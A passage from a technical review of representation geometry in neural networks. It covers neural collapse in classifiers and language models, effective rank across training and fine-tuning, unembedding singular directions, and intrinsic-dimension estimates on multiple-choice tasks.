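2. Measured from $\mu_G$, the means became equally long and equally far apart, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two. Three such means form an equilateral triangle, and four a regular tetrahedron.
3. Each class's row of output weights came to point the same way as its mean.
4. The network's choice came to match the class with the nearest mean.

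The last property follows from the second and third. For any state $h$,

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2(\mu_c-\mu_G)\cdot(h-\mu_G) + \|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2 .$$

The first and last terms are the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest product in the middle term. With suitable biases, the classifier also ranks classes by that product. The power diagram at the output layer then becomes a plain Voronoi diagram, with each boundary halfway between two means.

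To measure the first property, Papyan and colleagues compute

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\bigr),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of states around their class means and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the means around $\mu_G$. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it is not zero. Suppose class A has the states (3, 1) and (1, −1), and class B has (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the formula gives 1/8.

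*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses a simpler ratio. It divides the average squared distance of a state from its class mean by the average squared distance of a class mean from $\mu_G$. In this example the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. Moving every state nine tenths of the way to its class mean divides both measures by 100. Stretching the classes vertically raises only the simpler ratio, because the class means differ only horizontally and the first formula leaves out spread in every other direction.

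Test accuracy rose during the extra training in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the median change was 0.35 percentage points. Gains like these led researchers to link collapse with generalisation, meaning performance on new examples. But accuracy rising while collapse occurred does not show that collapse caused the gains. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset, accuracy fell for two of the three networks.

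### Why language is different

A language model is a classifier if each possible next token counts as a class. The symmetric arrangement puts all classes at equal distances from each other, which takes at least $C-1$ dimensions for $C$ classes. A plane, for example, can hold three such points but not four. Language models have far more tokens than hidden-state dimensions, so their tokens can't all be arranged this way. The arrangement also assumes classes of equal size, but token frequencies are very unequal.

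Many contexts have several correct next tokens, which is the most serious obstacle to hidden states gathering at one point per next token. More than half of the text sequences in TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three quarters of those. The model computes the same hidden state after this phrase each time, but the state belongs to the comma's class in some stories and to another token's class in others, so it can't be at both class means.

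Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that this obstacle shrinks as contexts get longer. A context of thousands of tokens almost never occurs twice, so it has only one next token in the training data. They trained transformers on artificial languages in which every input had exactly one correct label. In the simplest language, inputs such as "dark red, small circle" had the label "red circle". After 30 passes through the data, states for red circles were closer to states for red squares than to states for blue squares. After 10,000 passes, this similarity had faded and the states had moved towards the collapsed arrangement.

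Ordinary language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, and the paper leaves open what happens in that case. A context that appears once in the training text could still have continued with a different token. A model that collapsed onto the tokens that happened to occur would have memorised its training text.

Defining the classes differently would allow some collapse without losing information. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) groups contexts by which tokens can follow them, regardless of how often each does. Its theory predicts that states in the same group approach one direction but still encode different probabilities. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine close to 1 because they share a large first coordinate, but a readout of the second coordinate still separates them. A small transformer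 trained on about 400 distinct contexts showed the predicted pattern. The theory assumes at least as many hidden dimensions as vocabulary tokens, which large models don't have.

### 230 models trained on children's stories

For *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained 230 models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories. The stories contain 29,233 distinct tokens, and the widest models had 1,024 dimensions. The models also differed in depth, number of passes through the data (one, three or ten), and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

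For the spread within classes, they averaged this quantity over all pairs of tokens:

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^2},$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the average squared distance of the states of token $c$ from their mean. The first factor is a standard measure, and the second gives more weight to pairs that are hard to tell apart. Because equal distances are impossible with so many tokens, they also measured how evenly the means spread over a sphere.

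They then trained 21 copies of a two-layer model, varying only how the data were shuffled. The last two columns show how well each measure predicted differences in the copies' validation loss, which is the loss on held-out stories.

| Property | Measure | Larger models, more training | $R^2$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States gather at their mean | Formula above | Fell | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Means equally long | Variation in log length | Fell, then levelled off | 0.03 | 0.49 |
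| Means at equal angles | Variation in cosines | Rose with size, against collapse | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Means evenly spread on a sphere | Variation in log distances | Fell | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Rows point along means | Average cosine | Rose with training, no clear trend with size | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Rows equally aligned for all tokens | Variation in that cosine | Fell with width, rose with depth | 0.00 | 0.98 |
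| Nearest mean matches top token | Share of held-out positions | Rose | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

The 21 copies rule out model size as the reason for these correlations. With seven tests, a cautious threshold for $p$ is about 0.007, and only three correlations meet it: those for even spread, alignment of rows, and agreement with the nearest mean. All 21 models were small and trained on the data only once, and Wu and Papyan caution that the result may not hold for larger ones.

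Even the most heavily trained models stayed far from full collapse. In one with 12 layers and 1,024 dimensions, the within-class formula averaged 0.000177. The extra factor makes this number depend on the length of the states, so a small value doesn't by itself show collapse. The same model's class means had an average length of 107. If that length is in the same units as the states, the simpler ratio from the two-class example is roughly 8, compared with 0 for full collapse.

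The extra factor also weakens the evidence for a trend with size. Doubling the length of every state divides the score by four, and Wu and Papyan found that class means do get longer in wider and more trained models. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the paper had this problem. That version used the same fourth power of distance and reported a 145-fold improvement from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. A factor of 64 came from the number of dimensions alone, and without the extra factor the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Agreement with the nearest mean and spread over a sphere don't depend on length, so the problem doesn't affect them.

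### Does the spread within a class carry information?

Abrahao argues that the remaining spread is stored information, which no amount of training should remove. The paper examines 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on Wikipedia text, using the layer before the last. It sorts tokens into ten categories by clustering their means, then splits the total variance exactly into three parts:

$$\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2 \;+\; \sum_c n_c\|\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\|^2 \;+\; \sum_k N_k\|m_k-\mu_G\|^2 .$$

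Here $n_c$ is the number of positions followed by token $c$, and $N_k$ and $m_k$ are the count and mean for category $k$. $\mu_G$ is now the average over all positions. The three parts are the spread within each token's class, the differences between tokens in the same category, and the differences between categories.

| Model | Within token | Between tokens of a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
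| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In every model except GPT-2 XL, whose class means lie almost along a line, 79 to 91 percent of the variance is among hidden states with the same next token. Repeating the measurement on some of the models with about 25,000 tokens instead of about 500 hardly changed the shares.

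The "information floor" is a theorem about a category with two tokens, say "September" and "October". The difference between their logits is $u\cdot h$, where $u$ is the difference between their output rows. If the choice depends on context, $u\cdot h$ must vary, and it can vary only if the states do. The theorem states that

$$D \;\ge\; \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I ,$$

where $D$ is the average squared distance of the category's states from their mean, $\bar q$ the average probability of one of the tokens, $R$ an upper limit on the length of $u$, and $I$ the information, in nats, that the context gives about the choice. If the tokens are equally common and the context almost always settles which one follows, $I$ is about 0.69 and $D$ must be at least about $2.8/R^2$.

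This theorem rules out a single point for the whole category, but it allows neural collapse for individual tokens. If every "September" state sat at one point and every "October" state at another, the category would still have enough spread. The theorem also sets no minimum share of the variance, because longer output rows reduce the minimum spread. For categories with more than two tokens, this minimum spread is a conjecture.

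The measurements fit this narrower reading. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping, differences between the tokens of a category were larger where context mattered more to the choice. The information estimated from one model also predicted these differences in another, with a median rank correlation of 0.76 over 12 pairings, so the link probably doesn't come from computing both quantities in the same model. But the spread within tokens, by far the largest part, showed no such relation. Abrahao suggests that it stores context for the rest of the prediction. This is plausible, since two contexts that both continue with "October" can differ in which other tokens are likely, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

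Abrahao also attributes the shorter average output rows of some categories to weight decay. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared lengths of all rows, so the penalty on a category's average row grows with the number of different tokens in the category, regardless of how often they occur. In the simplified theory with two categories, a category with three times as many tokens as the other has an average row a third as long. Larger categories did have shorter average rows in all 24 cases tested, but the effect was much weaker than the theory predicts. Averaging alone could produce the same pattern, because differences between rows cancel more fully in a larger group. Abrahao acknowledges that the test included no models trained without weight decay.

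Separately, common tokens have class means closer to the overall average, so categories made up mostly of common tokens also have means closer to it. Shuffling tokens between categories while preserving their frequencies reproduced about 70 percent of the correlation between a category's total frequency and the length of its mean.

### Where the two studies conflict

Both studies find that token classes stay far from single points. They disagree about the effect of model size at least partly because of the length-dependent formula, but their disagreement about training is harder to resolve. Wu and Papyan found tighter token classes with more training and lower loss. In the Pythia models, the within-token share fell to 66 to 68 percent within roughly the first billion tokens of training, then rose above 83 percent while the loss kept falling. In OLMo-2, the share fell from 99 to 73 percent,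 then rose to 80 percent.

Shorter training might explain this. Ten passes through TinyStories amount to 4.7 billion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for a full Pythia run, so the small models' training may have ended before the later phase. They were also trained on the same simple stories repeatedly, which makes memorisation easier. Measuring the three shares in the TinyStories models would show whether their classes really tightened.

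The evidence on categories also contradicts a simple extrapolation from the artificial languages. The share between categories peaked early and then fell, as in *Structure Before Collapse*, but it later partly recovered in four of six Pythia models and in OLMo-2.

### What a collapse score says about generalisation

A low score on training data shows that a model has gathered the training examples tightly by class, but not that it will place new examples correctly. Hui and colleagues note that a network can collapse perfectly on its training images and still classify new ones at random. In their experiments, training images collapsed but test images did not, and larger training sets weakened the collapse on training images while bringing test images closer to it. Models trained for less than one pass over their data can generalise well without collapsing on it, so a high score doesn't show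 that a model generalises badly.

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network must gather its hidden states by class to generalise. They trained an image network with a reward for keeping the states within each class spread out. The states stayed spread out, and accuracy on held-out images did not change. However, the network may have spread them in directions that hardly affect its output, which would make the spread harmless. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, the states began to gather by class while the model was still memorising, before it could solve new problems. The paper leaves the question open for large language models.

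Complete collapse by next token would make a language model's predictions worse. Two contexts followed by a comma would share a hidden state even if a comma was 75 percent likely in one and 99.9 percent likely in the other, so the model would have to give both the same next-token probabilities. Among similar models trained on the same text, a lower score may still go with a lower loss, but anyone who can compute the score can measure the loss directly.

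To find out whether collapse helps or harms, researchers could train several copies of one language model on a single pass through the same text, with a penalty that tightens or loosens the clusters of hidden states that share a next token. They should measure the spread by its effect on the logits, so that rescaling the states or using directions that don't affect the output can't satisfy the penalty. A control penalty of equal strength on an unrelated property would show how much any penalty affects the loss. The comparison should separate held-out contexts with one likely continuation from those with several. If tightening raises the loss only where several tokens are likely, the spread carries information useful for prediction. If it lowers the loss where the next token is nearly certain, collapse helps there. If the loss stays the same in both groups, the measured spread has no bearing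 on generalisation in that model.

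## Do rank and spread predict what a model can do?

Effective rank and similar measures summarize a whole cloud of vectors without using labels or test questions. If they predicted ability, developers could use them to choose between checkpoints or to spot a model that will be hard to train further. Li and colleagues report that effective rank changes together with a model's abilities during training. But Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* and found that effective rank mostly reflected the training settings.

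Both findings can be true because the studies measure different matrices. Li and colleagues track each model's hidden states during training, while Kulkarni and colleagues mainly compare the unembedding matrices of finished models.

### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 web texts through successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They computed the effective rank of the final-layer hidden states at the end of each text. They call this measure RankMe, but their formula uses variances. As described earlier, the rank fell, grew and then fell again, and the models behaved differently in each phase.

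The rank falls quickly in the first phase, while the learning rate is still increasing. After 1,000 steps, OLMo-2 7B continued a sentence about a ship by repeating the word "dark" over and over.

In the second phase, as the rank grows, the model's predictions come to resemble a lookup in its training data. The team compared Pythia models with a program that finds the longest ending of a prompt that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. For questions from the trivia test TriviaQA, that ending was at most four tokens long in 72 percent of cases. The models' agreement with the program rose with the rank and peaked near the end of the phase.

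In the third phase, the rank shrinks and the agreement levels off or declines slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, rises steeply. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rises in both the second and third phases.

The evidence for these links is that the changes happen at the same time, and Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational". Across the checkpoints of six models, they report correlations of −0.62 to −0.89 between effective rank and SciQ accuracy. But accuracy also rose during the second phase, while rank was growing, so the correlation within that phase should be positive. The overall correlation therefore depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Anything else that changed steadily in the third phase would show a similar correlation with accuracy.

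The team also looked for the cause of the phases in a small linear model. All three appeared when some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes, as language models do. Without either condition, the rank only grew and then levelled off. In the accompanying theory, the strength $\sigma_i$ of each direction changes at a rate

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = c_i\,\sigma_i ,$$

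so strong directions gain the most. This alone doesn't explain the compression. If $c_i$ were the same for every direction, all of them would grow by the same factor and the effective rank would stay constant. The rank falls only if the dominant directions also have a larger $c_i$, which happens in the simulation but does not follow from the theorem.

### What happens when researchers remove directions

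In one of the study's experiments, Li and colleagues did intervene on the hidden states. They removed the principal axes with the most variance, or kept only those axes, and tested the models again on SciQ, where guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
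| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 95.4% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

At least on this test, the models need the many directions with little variance and can do without the few that dominate the spectrum. Li and colleagues conclude that a measure should cover the whole spectrum, but effective rank gives the most weight to the dominant directions. The result also fits poorly with the idea that the third phase improves a model by concentrating useful information in those directions, since removing them should then hurt performance.

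The comparison lacks a control that keeps or removes random directions. Keeping only 10 of Pythia-1B's 2,048 dimensions would probably ruin its answers, whichever 10 were kept. The experiment also tests finished models, so it can't show that the expansion caused the memorisation or that the compression caused the better trivia answers.

### Opposite effects after pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers marked to show which one people preferred. Many add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which the model receives a reward when a program confirms its answer, for example to a maths problem. Li and colleagues measured effective rank throughout these stages in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. Effective rank rose during the first two stages and fell during reinforcement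 learning.

The fall in rank coincided with less varied answers. On maths competition problems, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning was more likely than its predecessor to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. This can happen when training concentrates on solutions that already work. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time. Its chance of solving each problem at least once is 28 percent in 16 attempts and 99 percent in 256. If training raises the success rate to 50 percent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, the average chance across the two problems becomes 50 percent at both 16 and 256 attempts. Nobody tested whether keeping the rank high would have preserved the variety.

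The evidence on fine-tuning comes from another model, OLMo-2 1B. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints on one set of conversations and compared them with versions tuned on a second set. Later checkpoints had a higher rank, and their versions tuned on the first set won 9 percent of comparisons, down from 14 percent for earlier checkpoints. Li and colleagues took this to suggest that models with a higher rank are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. But the later checkpoints had also had more pretraining, which alone could explain the difference.

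Liu and colleagues found the opposite, so fine-tuning does not always expand the representation. In their supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B, effective rank fell at all four stages described earlier. They trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, and measured tokens throughout prompts and answers instead of only the last token of web texts. Either difference might explain the opposite result.

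Liu and colleagues also measured how well models learned a new task after different kinds of training. In all four models compared, code training led to the least collapse and the best score on the new task, while safety training led to the most collapse and the worst score. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 72.4 on the new task after code training and 67.0 after safety training. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, but safety training also differs from code training in its data and answer style. The paper describes a regression that would control for the current score and the amount of training, but doesn't report its coefficients.

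### The 108-model study

Kulkarni and colleagues trained OLMo-style models of six sizes, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. For each size they varied the batch size (how many texts contribute to each update), weight decay, learning rate, how far the learning rate falls by the end of training, and amount of text. They then measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix as a percentage of the maximum.

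| Setting increased | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Rises, mostly in small models | Falls, then rises |
| Weight decay | Rises | Rises in the two smallest sizes; larger models do better with a moderate amount |
| Learning rate | Changes little | Tends to fall in small models and rise in large ones |
| Final learning rate | Rises at the highest setting | Rises |
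| Training text | Rises | Falls |

Only increasing the amount of training text consistently raised rank and lowered loss together, as the usual view predicts, but the runs with more text also used larger batches, which raise rank on their own. A higher final learning rate raised rank but made the model worse. Some 28-million-parameter models with almost the same loss had ranks as far apart as 40 and 80 percent.

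The next table gives rank correlations between effective rank and loss in five tests. A negative number means models with a higher effective rank tended to have lower loss. The "adjusted" columns control for the training settings.

| Test | Unembedding, raw | Unembedding, adjusted | Hidden states, raw | Hidden states, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | −0.70 | −0.13 | 0.77 | −0.12 |
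| Transfer to program code | −0.67 | −0.13 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Text like the training data, after rounding the weights | −0.69 | −0.21 | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| Maths text, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | −0.18 | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| Original text, after the same fine-tuning | −0.63 | −0.18 | 0.88 | −0.05 |

The raw correlations look strong, but for hidden states, higher rank goes with higher loss, the opposite of the expected relationship. Model size probably explains much of this, because rank is measured as a share of the available dimensions, and small models may fill a larger share while predicting worse. After adjustment, the correlations are weak in every column. (Another table in the paper gives the first adjusted value as −0.26 instead of −0.13, which is still weak.) Loss on ordinary text predicted loss on code much better than rank did.

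Very low rank was associated with one practical weakness. Some of the smallest models, trained with little weight decay, performed well despite an extremely low rank, but rounding their weights to save memory made them much worse. However, models trained with little weight decay also tended to have the lowest loss on the original text after fine-tuning on other data. A developer who rejected every low-rank model would therefore lose some good ones.

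If a larger batch improves a model by raising the rank, controlling for batch size would remove the effect that the researchers want to detect. The adjusted correlations therefore show that rank adds little once the training settings are known, but not that changing the rank would have no effect. They also grew stronger with model size, from 0.02 in the smallest models to −0.48 in the largest, the only size at which the result was statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues warn against strong conclusions because they had 18 models per size. Their largest model is also tiny by current standards, so the relation in large models remains unknown.

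The study also found that the rank of the hidden states varied much less than the rank of the unembedding matrix and hardly changed with it, so a result about one matrix is weak evidence about the other. Kulkarni and colleagues reverse Li and colleagues' finding when summarising it, linking low rank to memorisation and high rank to generalisation.

### Why did Pythia-14M get worse?

The best-known argument that low rank harms models concerns the smallest Pythia models. Late in training, their loss stopped improving and then rose, which researchers call saturation. The effective rank of their unembedding matrices fell at about the same time, and earlier studies identified this drop as the cause of saturation.

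Kulkarni and colleagues tested the explanation by training OLMo-14M with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except for one architectural difference. Pythia runs each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel on the same input, while OLMo-14M runs attention first and feeds the result to the feed-forward block.

Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training as its rank dropped sharply. Neither happened in OLMo-14M. Training another OLMo-14M on only 8 billion tokens with a small batch size produced a much lower rank, but the loss still didn't rise. So small models don't always saturate, and a low rank isn't enough to make them.

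The second OLMo run is a strong but limited counterexample. It trained on 8 billion tokens in batches of 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each, or about 122,000 updates, nearly as many as the 143,000 in a full Pythia run. But it used less than 3 percent as much text. Its rank also fell gradually, so a sudden drop might still do damage that a gradual one doesn't.

Kulkarni and colleagues also write that low rank is not necessary for saturation. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the only model that got worse also lost rank. They would need a model that saturates while its rank stays high. They suspect that the parallel blocks are responsible, and training OLMo-14M with parallel blocks would test this directly. They also note that the largest singular value of Pythia-14M's unembedding matrix was much higher than in the OLMo versions.

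### Spread in directions the model reads

Effective rank and other measures of spread can be the same for a working model and a broken one. If we rotate every hidden state in the same way, the eigenvalues, distances and cosines stay the same. But the unembedding matrix doesn't rotate with them, so the logits change and the model may produce nonsense.

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) measures how well the distances between hidden states align with the directions that the unembedding matrix uses to compute logits, and compares this with the alignment for random subspaces of the same dimension. In seven Pythia models and three models from other families, the best layer's alignment exceeded the random average by 9 to 24 standard deviations.

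Pythia models with up to 1,024 dimensions gradually lost this alignment in their late layers during training, while those with 2,048 or more kept it. Neither the loss nor the spectral measures showed the difference. In the small models, a few dominant directions had rotated away from the readout, and removing them restored the alignment. These directions had hidden the useful structure, much as a few very large coordinates can hide similarities between words. The loss kept improving while the alignment fell, so alignment isn't a direct measure of ability either.

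In November 2026, Xu replaced the preprint with a study of a different question, whose main text omits the comparison of model sizes. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives a reason why spectral measures of the unembedding matrix can miss what matters for prediction. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50 percent, and a change raises one logit by $\epsilon$ and lowers the other by $\epsilon$. The logits move a squared distance of $2\epsilon^2$, and the prediction changes by a KL divergence of about $\epsilon^2/2$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the probabilities become 55 and 45 percent. The same change to two very unlikely tokens moves the logits just as far but has almost no effect on the prediction.

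The singular values of the unembedding matrix measure how far a change in the last hidden state moves the logits of the whole vocabulary, with every token counted equally. In ten models, Xu changed the last hidden state along the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values, and by the same length along random directions. Changes along the low-singular-value directions moved the logits less, but on average they changed the predictions and the loss several times as much. Much of the difference between the two most likely tokens lay along these directions. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

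Effective rank barely changes when such directions are removed. A matrix with 95 singular values of 1 and five of 0.1 has an effective rank of 96.7, in the version that Kulkarni and colleagues use. Deleting the five small directions lowers it only to 95, although they might distinguish "cup" from "glass". Xu found that removing the smallest directions from real unembedding matrices raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. When Xu removed 10 or 20 percent of the directions, choosing them by their expected effect on the prediction avoided this extra loss in all ten models.

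Spread was also a poor predictor of performance in a study of image models. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) reports a test of composition in which 26 models had to match pictures by which shape was in which position, while the colours changed. The participation ratio of the models' representations had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy. The paper also uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a representation responds to small changes in the input. Its effective rank, which measures how many independent ways the representation can move, had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy. The same kind of formula was therefore much more informative when applied to a model's responses than to its cloud of representations. Many of the models share a training method, so they provide fewer than 26 independent comparisons.

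### Raising the rank on purpose

Correlations can't show whether a higher rank helps, so some researchers change the rank deliberately. For example, the penalty that spread out output vectors in translation models helped the models handle rare tokens. Researchers also report better results with other methods, but those methods usually change more than the rank.

Seq-VCR (Arefin and colleagues, 2024) adds a training penalty that keeps the hidden states of middle layers varied. A small model trained this way multiplied five-digit numbers with 99.5 percent accuracy, while models of the same size without the method scored zero. That model also received extra "pause" tokens, which gave it more positions for intermediate work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more varied hidden states. LIMe (Gerasimov and colleagues, 2025) lets attention use hidden states from all earlier layers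 instead of only the previous one. This makes hidden states easier to tell apart and improves predictions, but direct access to earlier information could help even if the rank stayed the same.

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Spectrum*, start from a conflict between keeping tokens distinct and letting them share information. They describe each layer by a matrix that mixes the tokens' states, and divide its singular values $\sigma_i$ by the largest. Their measure of rank is the sum of the squares, and their measure of mixing is the gap $\gamma = 1-\sigma_2$. Because no later singular value exceeds $\sigma_2$, a matrix for $N$ tokens satisfies

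$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \;\le\; 1+(N-1)(1-\gamma)^2 .$$

For 1,000 tokens, the rank can reach about 251 when the gap is 0.5 but only 11 when it is 0.9. A layer that copies every token without mixing them has the highest possible rank, so a higher rank can't always be better.

The method adds a side path to each layer. The path computes a weighted average of the current and earlier tokens' states and adds the result to the residual stream. The window it averages over doubles in length from layer to layer. A small gate with about 50 learned parameters sets the path's strength according to the layer and the length of the text. On NoLiMa, which tests finding information in long texts, the model kept 83 percent accuracy at eight times its training length, about 30 points more than one competing design and 50 more than another.

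The side path raises a lower limit on the rank of the mixing matrix, but it also gives distant information a new route to the current token. NoLiMa tests whether a model can use distant information, so the new route alone could explain the gain. The strength of the path also matters. When Tao and colleagues replaced the gate with a fixed value, accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, fell to 21 percent, no better than guessing. A fair comparison would need a second side path that carries information just as far without raising the rank.

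Liu and colleagues tried a remedy that does not change the architecture. After the last of the four stages, they gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a short "refresh" on general instructions. Its effective rank rose from 58 to 64 percent of the available dimensions, and its score on the new task rose from 60.7 to 65.2. Both new values are close to those after the third stage, before the safety training. The average cosine between states, the spread of the output probabilities and the similarity to the original model also moved back towards their earlier values. The refresh seems to have partly undone the safety training, and the higher rank may be only one sign of that.

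## Does a fall in dimension mark the moment of decision?

A sheet of paper rolled into a tube takes up three dimensions, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Effective rank reflects how many dimensions the tube takes up, while intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed on the sheet. In the multiple-choice study by Joshi and colleagues, intrinsic dimension rose to a peak and then fell as questions passed through a model's layers, and they read the peak as a sign that the model was committing to an answer. If they are right, researchers could find the layer where a model decides without knowing how it decides.

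### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between hidden states. An estimator called TwoNN uses only each state's two nearest neighbours. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to them, and $\mu = r_2/r_1$. If the states around a point are evenly dense, the number expected within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, where $d$ is the dimension. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second, so

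$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}.$$

The average of $\ln\mu$ is therefore $1/d$. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, give the resulting estimate for $N$ states:

$$\hat d = \frac{N-1}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

Five states with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2 give an estimated dimension of 4/1.64, or about 2.4. In high dimensions, a state's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.047 in 15 and 1.035 in 20, so a fall from 20 dimensions to 15 raises the median ratio by only about 0.01.

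The method assumes that the density hardly changes between a state and its second-nearest neighbour, and that the surface is nearly flat over that distance. It also needs enough samples for the neighbours to be close. In high dimensions they rarely are, so the estimate comes out too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* finds that this underestimation grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Noise can raise the estimate, because small random differences in every direction matter most at the shortest distances.

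A variant called GRIDE compares more distant neighbours, such as the 20th and the 40th. It is less sensitive to noise, but it requires the density to be even over a larger area. Joshi and colleagues used both methods, along with two versions of a third that averages over 12 to 24 neighbours, and found similar curves with all four. Their smallest dataset has 872 questions, so 40 neighbours make up almost 5 percent of it.

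### The rise and fall on multiple-choice questions

The team used ten datasets of questions with two or four options and recorded vectors at the last token of the prompt, where the model must produce a letter. At every layer, they estimated the dimension of the residual stream and, separately, of the vectors that the feed-forward block adds to it. They also applied the logit lens to the residual stream and counted how often the correct letter ranked first.

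The hump was clearest in the feed-forward outputs, while the residual stream changed more gradually. On science and maths questions, accuracy rose most sharply after the peak. On COPA, a test that asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third, accuracy rose as the dimension fell. But the clearest humps are in the vectors a single block adds, while accuracy reflects everything the blocks have added so far.

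*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) uses GRIDE to estimate the dimension of the normalised residual stream at each layer of Llama 3 8B, on 9,181 four-option questions. The dimension was 2.5 after the first attention block, reached 14 near layer 16 of 32, and fell sharply over the next three layers. With five worked examples in the prompt, the peak was 16.5. A fine-tuned version had about the same accuracy as the model with five examples, but its peak was 21, so the height of the peak is a poor guide to accuracy.

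They also sorted the states into clusters. In the early layers, five examples made the clusters closely match the 57 subjects of the questions. At the best layer, 75 of 77 clusters had more than 80 percent of their members from a single subject. In the later layers, the clusters matched the answer letters instead, most clearly in the fine-tuned model. Llama 2 7B showed the same change from subjects to answers without any peak in dimension, so a model can evidently reorganise its states around the answer without one. The clusters show that change more directly than dimension does, because researchers can check them against the answers.

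### What the format would produce anyway

The low dimension at both ends of the hump can be explained without a decision. Every prompt in the study by Joshi and colleagues ends with "Answer:", so the last token starts from the same embedding each time (apart from position information in some models). Differences between questions can reach that token only through attention, so the dimension has to start low. At the other end, the model only needs to rank a few letters, and three differences between logits are enough to rank four letters. We should therefore expect some rise and fall in any model that takes in a question and prints a letter, including one that guesses.

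The format doesn't determine how far the dimension falls, because the model can keep information that doesn't affect the output. The table gives the dimension of the last feed-forward block's output for some of the models. The task in AG News is to choose the topic of a news report from four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. COPA has two options.

| Model | AG News accuracy | AG News dimension | COPA accuracy | COPA dimension |
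|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25.3% | 19.0 | 48.9% | 15.4 |
| Phi-1 | 22.7% | 30.3 | 48.3% | 20.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.3% | 15.1 | 74.3% | 26.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79.4% | 14.6 | 84.8% | 15.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.7% | 20.1 | 80.1% | 27.7 |

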